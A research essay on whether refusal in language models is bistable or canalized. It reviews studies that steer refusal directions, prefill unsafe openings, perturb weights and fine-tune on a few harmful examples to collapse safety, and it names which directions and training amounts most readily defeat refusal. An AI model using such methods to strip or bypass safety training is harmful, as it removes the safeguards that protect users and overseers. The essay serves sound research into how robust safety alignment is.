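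The average effect is small, but some effects are larger. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Because they had selected conversations that went badly, some would have improved on a second attempt anyway. In one model, Qwen3 14B, the replacements helped more than rerunning the conversations unedited.

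No published experiment appears to have applied this method to refusal, although it would show whether a model's own refusals make later ones more likely. Adding several neutral turns before the final request would also show whether any effect fades.

### Sudden changes in long conversations

Under steady pressure, a bistable model might keep the same behavior for many turns and then switch abruptly. An exploratory study of 26 long dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B reported this pattern. Fourteen dialogues tested an instruction never to use contractions, and the other 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of those the change looked sharp, most often around turn 10.

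This is weak evidence of a switch between two stable states. The activations come from every fifth turn, so a change spread over four turns would look like a jump. A single "don't" is enough to break a rule against contractions, so the outcome is all-or-none whatever happens inside the model. A steady drift in the log-odds can also look like a jump, as it can when examples accumulate. If the log-odds rise by 1 per turn, the probability of breaking the rule goes from 10% to 90% in less than five turns. An increase in variability is a common warning sign of a tipping point, but the experiment found none before the break.

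*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) also describes shifts between regimes over a conversation, using variables such as "pressure". It presents these variables as a way to describe conversation logs and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. A release test would show whether the changed behaviour lasts once the pressure stops.

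## Persistence within an answer and in models fed their own output

A single answer contains feedback too, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers can therefore run a release test inside one reply by stopping the steering partway through.

### Why the opening matters

Safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues reported this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after they were trained as assistants. They argue that safety would be harder to undo if later training did not change the probabilities of those early tokens.

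Shallow training can make a model seem committed to an answer without any feedback. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the first five tokens and a 0.1% chance at each later one. Only about 1% of replies get past the first five tokens without a refusal, but 90% of those continue for another 100 tokens without one. They stay compliant only because they have passed the tokens where the model usually refuses.

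How far into a response training suppresses unsafe text depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after training in stages. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that supplied the first words of an unsafe reply.

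A model partway through a harmful answer still has information that the answer is harmful, so continued compliance doesn't require losing that information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into partly written answers, and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart at those tokens as the answers grew longer. Activations at the last token of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal.

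### Held until the end of a sentence

A model's tendency to write grammatical sentences can briefly delay a change in its reply. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces a study that traced steps of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model began to answer a disguised request for dangerous information before it had recognised what the request was, and it refused only after finishing the sentence. The researchers traced the delay to internal features (patterns of activation that represent recognisable ideas) that favour a grammatical continuation.

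The same pressure can sustain a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes, describes an oddly spelled question about how to detect a bomb. Claude refused to answer, and its wording wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. The researchers traced that wording to the idea of a bomb and the reply's opening words, "I do not provide", which had to be followed by something the model would refuse. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead, a topic the model does not normally refuse.

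The first example is in effect a natural release test, because the grammatical pressure ended with the sentence and refusal returned. If the opening words had moved the model into a stable compliant state, it would have kept complying in the next sentence. This one example shows that a model can begin to comply and then recover without outside help, but not how often this happens.

### Stopping the steering partway

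In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu steered single neurons that switch a model from addition to multiplication or from English to Chinese, then stopped steering to see whether the change would last. Multiplication persisted in 8% to 33% of cases, and Chinese in 83% to 100%.

To find out why the model kept writing in Chinese, Liu supplied the opening of an answer without steering. The model then wrote in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when the opening was in Chinese, and on none when it was the model's usual English opening. Liu concludes that the persistence is "in-context momentum" from the text already written, not a bistable state held by the neuron.

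The control is good evidence about where the memory is stored, but it does not rule out bistability. In both cases the prompt and weights were the same and the steering was zero, yet the model continued in whichever language the answer had begun. The text already written could sustain the language, much as a mature frog egg's own proteins keep it mature after the progesterone is gone.

With steering strength as the input, the release test shows that the model's output depends on history. At zero steering, the model writes English if it has not been steered before and usually writes Chinese if it has. The test does not show whether the Chinese would last indefinitely or gradually disappear, or whether it would continue after a few English words were inserted into the answer. A stable state should recover from such a small disturbance.

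Multiplication may have reverted because the switch to it took longer to appear in the text, and the text can't sustain a change that hasn't yet appeared there. No prompt switched to multiplication within the first six tokens at any of 13 steering strengths, and the product first appeared at the eighth token. Stronger steering did not make it appear sooner. The switch to Chinese, however, appeared in the first token except near the threshold.

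### Thirty-two tokens of steering

In Liu's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal returned if steering stopped early, but not if it had lasted about 32 tokens. In Qwen2.5 3B, the change became lasting immediately. Interventions that acted on more of the network took less time to produce a lasting change.

A bistable system would produce the Llama result, in which the effect of brief steering fades and the effect of longer steering lasts. The timing of refusals could also explain it. If nearly all the model's refusals begin within the first 32 tokens, steering through that stretch takes the model past the point where it would have refused, and it can keep complying without any feedback to sustain the change.

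An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the model another chance to refuse after the steering stops, such as a new section of the answer or a repeat of the request. The model should refuse again if it complied only because it had passed the point where refusals usually start, but should keep complying if the text so far sustains compliance.

It also matters whether the model had begun to carry out the request or had only stopped refusing. The neuron in this test, like another of Liu's Llama neurons, stopped refusals without producing any usable help. For other Llama neurons that did produce usable content, the share of replies containing it levelled off only after 96 to 128 tokens. Not refusing and carrying out a request are therefore separate events, and an experiment that examines only the first 32 tokens would detect the first but not the second.

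### Text or stored activations

The stored keys and values of the steered tokens could also carry an effect past the end of steering.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out how much a single steered token could do. For a given later token, an attention head computes

output = Σⱼ *aⱼ***v**ⱼ / Σⱼ *aⱼ*, with *aⱼ* = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ/√*d*)

Here **q** is the later token's query, **k**ⱼ and **v**ⱼ are the key and value of earlier token *j*, and *d* is the length of the key. The key determines how much weight an earlier token gets, and the value determines what it contributes.

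Suppose the last token of a prompt has weight 1 and value 2, and an extra instruction would add a token with weight 3 and value 6. Together they have a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. A single token with weight 4 and value 5 would contribute the same. Steering changes both the key and the value of the existing token, so the right steering vector can make that token contribute as much as the pair. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some change to the token's activation alters its weight without altering its value. The proof covers one later activation at one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed, and the match gets worse as that activation changes.

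They then steered four models on five tasks, starting at the last token of the prompt and stopping soon afterwards. Steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, and did less damage to the models' general abilities. In some tasks the steering was meant to set the format of the final answer, and it still worked after the model had written out its reasoning. The effect could have persisted through either the stored activations or the text.

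In a release test, it matters whether stored activations or text carries the effect. Stored activations stay fixed once computed, so they act like an input that remains switched on. If they carry the effect, the experimenter has not fully removed the push. Compliant text, by contrast, can lead the model to write more compliant text.

Liu's control with a supplied opening avoids the problem, since no token had been steered, but it covered only the switch to Chinese. For refusal, the clearest separation comes from *Beyond a Single Direction*. On 100 harmful requests, the researchers combined different versions of the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with and without steering:

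| Reasoning given to the model | Steered while answering | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 0% |
| Original | yes | 39% |
| None | yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | no | 48% |

The last row is a release test on refusal, in which the researchers stopped steering the model and had it read the reasoning it had written under steering. That text alone made it comply with about half the requests, and it went back to refusing the rest. The original reasoning had the opposite effect, since steering produced more compliance with no reasoning than with the original reasoning in place.

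A threshold response without memory of its own fits these averages well, so they do not require a switch. If the text and the steering each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of compliance, the rates of 39%, 48% and 94% imply that the model would comply about 4% of the time with neither. The observed rate was 0%, but it could not have been higher because the researchers had chosen requests that the model refused.

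The experiment also covers only one pass through the loop, from the reasoning to the answer. Feedback would require compliant reasoning to lead to further compliant reasoning. Researchers could test for this by giving the model half of the steered reasoning, letting it write the rest without steering, and repeating this several times. If the feedback is weak, the rate of compliance would drift back towards zero, but if it is strong, the model would keep complying with some requests.

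### Slowing near the threshold

Liu takes the growing delay near the threshold for switching to Chinese as a sign that the change is continuous and has no hysteresis. But the delay does not rule out an abrupt switch, because bistable systems also slow down near a threshold.

Jones shows this for a language model in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, kept receiving its own output as input and could settle into repeating "is it" endlessly. When Jones raised the steering strength past a certain value, that pattern ceased to be stable and vanished, but the model lingered near it before moving on. If *u* is the distance from the place where the pattern vanished and ε is how far the steering is past the threshold, each repetition changes *u* by roughly

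*a*ε + *bu*²

where *a* and *b* are constants with the same sign. Near *u* = 0 the second term almost disappears, so the system creeps along in small steps. Adding up the time spent there gives about π/√(*ab*ε) repetitions. Jones calculated *ab* from the model's own derivatives and got 122.9. At 0.001 past the threshold, the formula gives about 9 repetitions, and at 0.0001 it gives about 28.

Jones also used the same theory to predict such delays at four thresholds before running the tests. In 42 of 48 cases, the prediction was within one step of the measured delay, where a step is one full repetition of the pattern. Slowing can therefore accompany the sudden loss of a stable state in a real language model.

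Liu's delays change far more steeply than this formula allows. With the threshold at a cos θ of about 0.15, where Liu's own fit puts it, they imply an exponent of nearly 5 instead of one half. (Liu does not interpret the exponent.)

The delays fit better with the simpler explanation that the model changes language when it reaches a point in the text where changing is easy. If the steering strengths were evenly spaced, each step divided the delay by roughly three. Waiting times shrink this way when an event has a small chance of happening at each token and each step in steering adds the same amount to its log-odds. Such a process has no special slowing at its threshold, and it leaves open whether the new language will last.

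### Hallucinations that are hard to correct

Akarlar's (2026) study of false answers, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, appears to give stronger evidence for stable states. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5 1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. Since the prompt was identical each time, the random choice of tokens must have caused the difference.

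Akarlar then copied an activation from one answer into another at a single layer and token. Copying from a false answer into a correct one made it false in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected a false answer in at most 33.3%. Based on these results, Akarlar describes hallucination as a basin that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave.

The prompts may explain much of the asymmetry. When Akarlar sampled new answers to them, only 10.4% were correct. If the copied activation did nothing but disrupt the answer and make the model start afresh, most correct answers would turn false and few false ones would turn correct. The paper's controls, which use irrelevant activations, test only whether false answers become correct. Copying an activation from one correct answer into another would show how much of the damage to correct answers comes from disruption.

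The evidence that correction requires replacing activations at several tokens is weak too. Replacing them at one token corrected 12.5% of false answers, and replacing them at four tokens corrected 33.3%. But in another series in the same paper, one-token replacement at the same layer corrected 29.2%. Each rate comes from 24 trials, so the apparent benefit of using more tokens could be noise.

Akarlar also found that the model's predictions for correct and false answers diverged immediately rather than gradually. A different first word is enough to cause this. If one answer begins with "Yangon" and another with "Mandalay", the model will predict different next words whether or not either answer is a stable state.

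### Two stable patterns in one model

Jones's experiments provide the best example of bistability in a language model, although the set-up was unusual. Jones averaged the input vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the average back to the model instead of adding one chosen token to the text. The prompt stayed fixed and each average replaced the last one, so the average was the only part of the system's state that changed.

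At one combination of steering strength and temperature, the model could settle into either of two patterns. From one starting vector, its most probable tokens repeated "is it". From another, they repeated "The existence", each time in a new paragraph. Everything except the starting vector was the same. (Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher one spreads the probability over more tokens.)

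To map where both patterns occur, Jones ran the model from several starting vectors and also swept across the settings, starting each run from the final state of the neighbouring run. Nobody seems to have done such a sweep for refusal. Both families of patterns appeared at 9,675 of 49,152 combinations of settings, or about a fifth of the region. For one combination, a computer calculation with strict bounds on rounding error proved that two stable repeating patterns coexist.

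The patterns also resisted small disturbances. Jones ran 384 loops twice, changing only how the hardware grouped the calculations, which alters the rounding. Of 192 loops that had settled into a repeating pattern, 182 stayed within 1% of their first run for all 1,500 steps. Of 192 chaotic loops, which never settle, 190 drifted more than 1% from their first run.

The strength of the feedback depends on how close the tokens' probabilities are. With two possible tokens at probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. A small change to the input can shift the average a long way in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Jones proves that at a high enough temperature the feedback is so weak that the loop always ends in the same state, wherever it started.

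In ordinary text generation, unlike in this loop, the context grows and each step selects a single token. The detailed experiments used steering related to philosophy, and the output was a few words repeated endlessly. The results show that a trained transformer can be bistable when its output is fed back as input, but they give no estimate of how likely bistability is for refusal in a conversation.

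### Pushing a loop of ordinary text

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini continue a text for 30 steps, reading its own earlier output each time. Kaplanski inserted new text at one step and later checked whether the run had ended up in a different cluster of similar content from a run without the insertion.

Two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, purely because of random sampling. Inserting about 40 tokens was enough to raise this to 50%. The largest increase over the 35% baseline was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

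A lasting change was harder to produce. In one version of the loop, the model could see only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text had usually dropped out of view before the end, which makes this version close to a release test. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of runs left their original cluster and were outside it at the end. Only about 16% ended in the cluster they had entered at the insertion, but that figure may be too low because the cluster recorded at that moment mostly reflects the inserted text.

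In another version, the model's input included the whole history. The share of runs that left their cluster and finished outside it then passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500. Comparing the two versions suggests that much of the lasting effect came from the inserted text staying in the input until the end, so this rise may not reflect a switch with a threshold, although it looks like one.

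Kaplanski also tried loops in which each output replaced all the earlier text. Nearly every run switched when the inserted text became the next input, but only 12% to 32% switched when the model received the insertion for one step and the loop did not store it. As in Liu's test with Chinese, a brief influence had much less effect when it was not written into the text.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

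A simple model shows when feedback through text could make refusal bistable. Let *s* be the share of the sentences so far that comply with the request, and let the log-odds that the next sentence complies be

*h* + κ(2*s* − 1)

Here *h* describes the request and κ is the strength of the feedback. In a long text, *s* settles where the probability of a compliant sentence equals the share already there. For a borderline request (*h* = 0), the two are equal only at 50% if κ is 2 or less. Above 2, a small rise in *s* near 50% causes a larger rise in the probability, as extra Mos leads to more Mos in a frog egg. The text then moves towards one of two stable mixtures, which at κ = 3 contain 7% and 93% compliant sentences.

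The carryover of about 1.5 in conversations sorted by topic would fall short of this, and similar questions probably inflated it. Feedback between sentences in the same answer could be stronger, because the sentences share a grammar and a subject.

Two stable mixtures require much more feedback when the request is one the model clearly ought to refuse. At κ = 3, they exist only if the model would comply between 40% and 60% of the time after an even mixture of sentences. If it would refuse 99% of the time after an even mixture, κ would have to exceed about 8.

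The release tests on refusal by Liu and in *Beyond a Single Direction* used requests that the models normally refuse, where this kind of bistability is hardest to produce. Neither study measured κ. To measure it, an experimenter could choose borderline requests, give the model partial answers with different shares of compliant sentences, and record the log-odds that the next sentence complies. The model would have to process each partial answer without steering, so that only the text could carry the memory.

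## How refusal withstands small changes to activations and weights

Researchers can test whether refusal is canalized by disturbing a model and measuring how much its refusals change. They have disturbed both activations, which correspond to an embryo's surroundings, and weights, which correspond to its genes. Most of the experiments on weights measured refusal, but most of those on activations studied how models compute in general without measuring it.

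### Flat regions between prompts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mixed the activations of two prompts. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", and the last word was "very" in one and "in" in the other. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt. They then ran the rest of the model on a series of mixtures, from all of the first activation to all of the second, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

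In a small Qwen2 model, when one prompt's activation was mixed in increasing shares into that of a dissimilar prompt, the output barely moved at first, jumped, and then barely moved again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and another in "a cloud of dust", the change was close to proportional, meaning that a 10% share of the second activation would move the output about 10% of the way. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions" and similar ones in the same region.

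Training produces these regions. Models with random initial weights gave nearly straight lines. The jump became sharper as training went on, and it was also sharper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. So a trained model is less sensitive than an untrained one near the activations it normally produces, and more sensitive at the borders between regions.

Heimersheim and Mendel's *interim research report* (2024) had already described such flat stretches in GPT-2 and called them activation plateaus. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), plateaus surround the activations a model produces but not random points with similar statistics.

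A plateau with a sharp edge is a threshold response. Each mixture gives the same output whichever end of the series the experimenter starts from, so these experiments are not evidence of bistability.

### Error correction and the exponent *p*

Error correction may explain plateaus. Models probably represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then cannot all be perpendicular, so one active concept produces faint false signals of others. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a signal of strength 10 along one produces a signal of strength 1 along the other. A model that ignores signals below 3 would remove this error and also ignore small disturbances.

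Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a prediction of this explanation. A model that corrects errors should respond more readily to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of several. The researchers rotated an activation **a** by an angle α towards a direction **d**, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to **a**:

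new activation = cos α · **a** + sin α · |**a**| · **d**

Rotating an activation leaves its length unchanged, so a given angle moves it the same distance in every direction. The rotation was usually applied at layer 2, and its effect was measured by how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves this later activation more than a set distance.

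They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. Let *x* and *y* be the parts of the push along each direction, measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with

*xᵖ* + *yᵖ* = 1

At *p* = 2 the edge of the plateau is a circle, so a push that mixes the two directions leaves the plateau at the same size as a push along either one alone. As *p* grows, the edge approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold regardless of the push along the other. To leave the plateau, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as a push along one direction. This factor is 1 at *p* = 2, about 1.05 at *p* = 2.3, and 1.41 in the limit of a square.

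The main set of directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The concepts included gender, sentiment, natural languages and programming languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent *p* was 2.30 over 318 pairs of these directions, and 2.02 for pairs of random directions. Subtracting the activations of randomly paired texts also gave a median of 2.02, so the excess over 2 depends on the concepts and not just on the subtraction. The exponent was also above 2 for meaningful directions in five other models.

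An extra push of 5% is small, but it grows with the number of directions in the mixture. If the same rule holds for *N* equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, an even mixture of them would need a push *N*^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as one along a single direction. For 1,000 directions, the push would need to be 57% larger.

The true exponent may also be higher, because the directions are only estimates of the ones the model uses. In a small artificial network whose true directions were known, *p* was 3 to 3.4, but it fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the researchers tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

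Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may have another cause. Training might produce broad robustness without correcting errors, or later layers might return unusual activations to the set that the model normally produces. Either way, the result for *p* shows that models treat some directions differently from mixtures of them. The refusal direction comes from a similar subtraction of averages, so it might behave the same way, but the researchers did not test it.

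### Whether disturbed activations return to their path

Waddington's idea of canalization also included a return to the normal path of development. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for a similar return inside Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the layers as time steps and used PCA to reduce an activation's path to two dimensions. They then moved the activation to various points in that plane and followed it through the next few layers.

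Activations that were shifted at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards their original path. Those shifted at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those shifted at layer 31, the last layer, recovered even less. The paper's summary places the "attractor-like" behaviour in the lower layers, but these results better support placing it in the middle layers.

Experiments that remove whole layers show the same pattern. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token when researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage.

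The evidence that moved activations return to their path is limited. Fernando and Guitchounts used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The line is a film computer's refusal, but the experiment did not measure whether the model refused anything. They also rebuilt each moved activation from two numbers, which discarded most of its other information. An activation could return to its path in two dimensions and remain far from it in the other 4,094.

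A disturbance can also become less important without any correction. Layers add to the residual stream, so a disturbance stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. If a disturbance stays at length 5 while the stream grows from length 10 to 100, its relative size falls from 50% to 5%. To demonstrate active correction, an experimenter would have to show that the disturbance shrinks in absolute size across all dimensions.

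*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) seems to contradict the idea of attractors. The researchers simplified the combined effect of attention and the feed-forward network to a rule for how an activation's direction changes, then searched for directions that the rule leaves almost unchanged. Such a direction resembles an attractor if small deviations from it shrink in every dimension, and a saddle if they shrink in some dimensions and grow in others. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, 116 of 140 candidate directions were saddle-like, 16 had deviations that grew in every dimension, and only 8 were attractor-like.

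The two findings are compatible. Activations could return to a path without ever settling at a fixed point, like the ball in Waddington's landscape. A fixed point is a saddle even if deviations grow in only one dimension and shrink in all the others, so a saddle may be stable against most disturbances. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, saddles should therefore be common even if deviations usually shrink.

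Neither study shows how stable a modern model's computation is. Mudarisov and colleagues warn that their labels describe approximate candidates and do not establish stability. Their largest model in this analysis had 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model. They also did not measure refusal.

### Which directions refusal is sensitive to

Vu and Nguyen (2025) controlled refusal in *Angular Steering* by rotating activations within a plane that contains the refusal direction. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20°, gave a hedged example at 100°, complied at 200°, and suggested an educational website instead at 300°.

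A targeted change in activations can therefore overcome refusal. Measuring how robust refusal is would require comparing this effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions. Applying the same rotation in a random plane would be an unfair comparison, because a rotation moves only the part of the activation that lies in its plane. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a random plane typically contains about 2.4% of an activation's length, and even a half-turn would move the activation by only about 5% of its length. The refusal plane should contain more, because harmful and harmless prompts differ strongly along the refusal direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's method avoids this problem by making all the pushes equally large.

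Azizi and colleagues measured how much a model's sensitivity to steering varies with direction. They calculated how sharply the probability of a refusal's first word curves as the steering vector changes. For refusal, the curvature along the most sensitive direction was 143 to 1,990 times that along the least sensitive one they estimated, depending on the model and layer. If the response were purely quadratic, a push along the least sensitive direction would need to be 12 to 45 times as long as one along the most sensitive direction to change behaviour by the same amount.

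They also took a vector meant to strengthen refusal and kept only its component along the 15 most sensitive directions. Steering with this component weakened refusal on 100% of test prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, 97% to 99% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 61% to 72% in Mistral 7B. The experiment measured only the first word of the refusal and did not test whether the effect lasted into the rest of the reply.

### The safety basin

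The best-known evidence that refusal withstands random changes comes from experiments on weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to all the weights of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled the numbers to each layer and increased their size in steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies without a stock refusal phrase.

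Peng and colleagues found that refusal stayed at its original level over a range of small changes, which they call the safety basin, then dropped abruptly when the changes got larger. Larger models had wider basins. Scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy instead fell gradually from the start. The researchers report that the models still wrote fluently after refusal collapsed, which suggests that the collapse wasn't just the result of the models producing nonsense that contained no refusal phrases.

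This "basin" is a region of weights with the same behaviour. It is not a basin in the dynamical sense, because nothing moves the weights back after a disturbance. Each setting of the weights gives one refusal rate for a given prompt, so even at the sharp edge the rate does not depend on what the weights were before.

Saturation could explain much of the shape. Suppose that a random change of relative size *r* lowers the log-odds of every behaviour by 200*r*². Refusal of a harmful request starts at a log-odds of 8, and some other behaviour starts at 0.5:

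| Size of weight change *r* | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.97% | 99.94% | 99.8% | 97% | 50% | 1% |
| Other behaviour | 62% | 50% | 18% | 2% | 0.06% | <0.01% |

Refusal appears to have a flat basin with a steep edge, while the other behaviour declines from the start, although both lose the same amount of log-odds. Peng and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which hides small changes in log-odds. The contrast between refusal and test scores is therefore weak evidence that refusal is specially protected. The steep edge does suggest that the model stops refusing different harmful requests at similar sizes of change, because the average would have declined gradually if those sizes varied widely.

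### How little training it takes

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can quickly take a model out of the safety basin. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama 2 7B complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning, 85.2% after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and 95.4% after 100. Vicuna 7B's compliance rose from 2.5% to 89.2% after 10 examples and 96.7% after 100. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, compliance stayed at or below 1.3%.

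*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

The basin is wide in most directions and narrow in a few. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stayed safe over a much wider range of weight changes along the direction in which safety training had moved the weights than along a harmful direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

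### Why random changes miss and training does not

Springer and colleagues explain why a random change seldom does much damage. For a small change **Δ** to the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ **Δ**ᵀ**F****Δ**

where the matrix **F** records how sensitive the model's safe replies are to changes in each direction. If only *d* of *n* directions matter, a random change has about √(*d*/*n*) of its length in those directions. With 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a number chosen for illustration, that share is about 0.012%. A random change would have to be about 8,400 times as long as an aimed one to move the model equally far along the sensitive directions.

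We would expect a wide safety basin in a space with billions of dimensions, even if no mechanism protected refusal. Canalization would require refusal to be more robust than this baseline.

Training on harmful examples pushes the weights along sensitive directions from the start. Training on harmless examples may initially avoid these directions, but Springer and colleagues prove that it can still curve into them. Their proof assumes that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, that training initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them. The distance the weights move along these directions then grows at least as fast as the square of the training time *t*. The damage depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as *t*⁴ early in training. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage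 by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure.

The researchers tested parts of this account on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as they had assumed. They also scored how far fine-tuning on seven datasets had moved the weights along those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did little, with one exception. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the score did not reliably indicate damage. They did not measure how the damage grew with time, so the fourth-power law remains a theoretical result.

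### What survives fine-tuning

A model that has stopped refusing may still have much of the structure behind refusal. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how the training loss varied around a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The shape of this loss landscape differed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general text. Because these percentages describe the loss and not the model's replies, they do not show that the model would still refuse.

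Refusal can also return after little further training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers weakened refusal by training a model on 5,000 harmless examples, then restored it with 50 safety examples. This suggests that the harmless training had moved the model across the border between refusing and complying without erasing what it had learned about refusing.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning distorts the cone of refusal directions, mostly in the middle and late layers. Adding a moderate penalty on this distortion during fine-tuning made the model much safer and only slightly less useful. But because the penalty is imposed from outside, its success does not show that models have a buffer of their own.

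### Whether this is canalization

Refusal may be canalized even if fine-tuning easily disrupts it. Training resembles selection more than random mutation, because it favors changes that serve the training objective. A process can resist most random changes and still give way to selected ones, as crossvein development did in Waddington's flies.

Robustness to random changes does not establish canalization either, since the number of dimensions and saturation could explain it. Stronger evidence would come from damaging a suspected buffer, as Rutherford and Lindquist did with the protein Hsp90. The nearest equivalent in a language model may be the system prompt, an instruction that developers place before the conversation. Peng and colleagues scored each model by its average safety across random weight changes, on a scale where 100 is best. Removing the system prompt lowered the score from 74.1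 to 20.8 in one version of Mistral 7B, but only from 85.3 to 80.7 in Llama 2 7B.

The score falls if random changes do more damage or if the model refuses less often before any change, so the large drop in Mistral does not show that the system prompt is a buffer. Separating these two causes would require requests that the unchanged model refuses equally often with and without the system prompt.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues compared refusal with compliance using jailbreak prompts, which attackers design to make a model comply with harmful requests. Slight random changes to the weights made these attacks succeed much less often, although similar changes left ordinary refusals intact. Compliance obtained this way is therefore more fragile than refusal. But attackers had developed the prompts against particular models, so the attacks may have depended on details of the original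 weights. The test also included only six prompts for Llama 2, and four of them worked on the unchanged model.

A fairer test would compare refusal with another trained behaviour, such as answering in a fixed format, using prompts for which both start at the same log-odds. The experimenter would make the same random changes to the model's weights in both cases and measure how quickly the log-odds of each behaviour fall. If those of refusal fall more slowly, refusal has some protection of its own, and calling it canalization would be justified. If both fall at the same rate, the robustness is a general property of the network.
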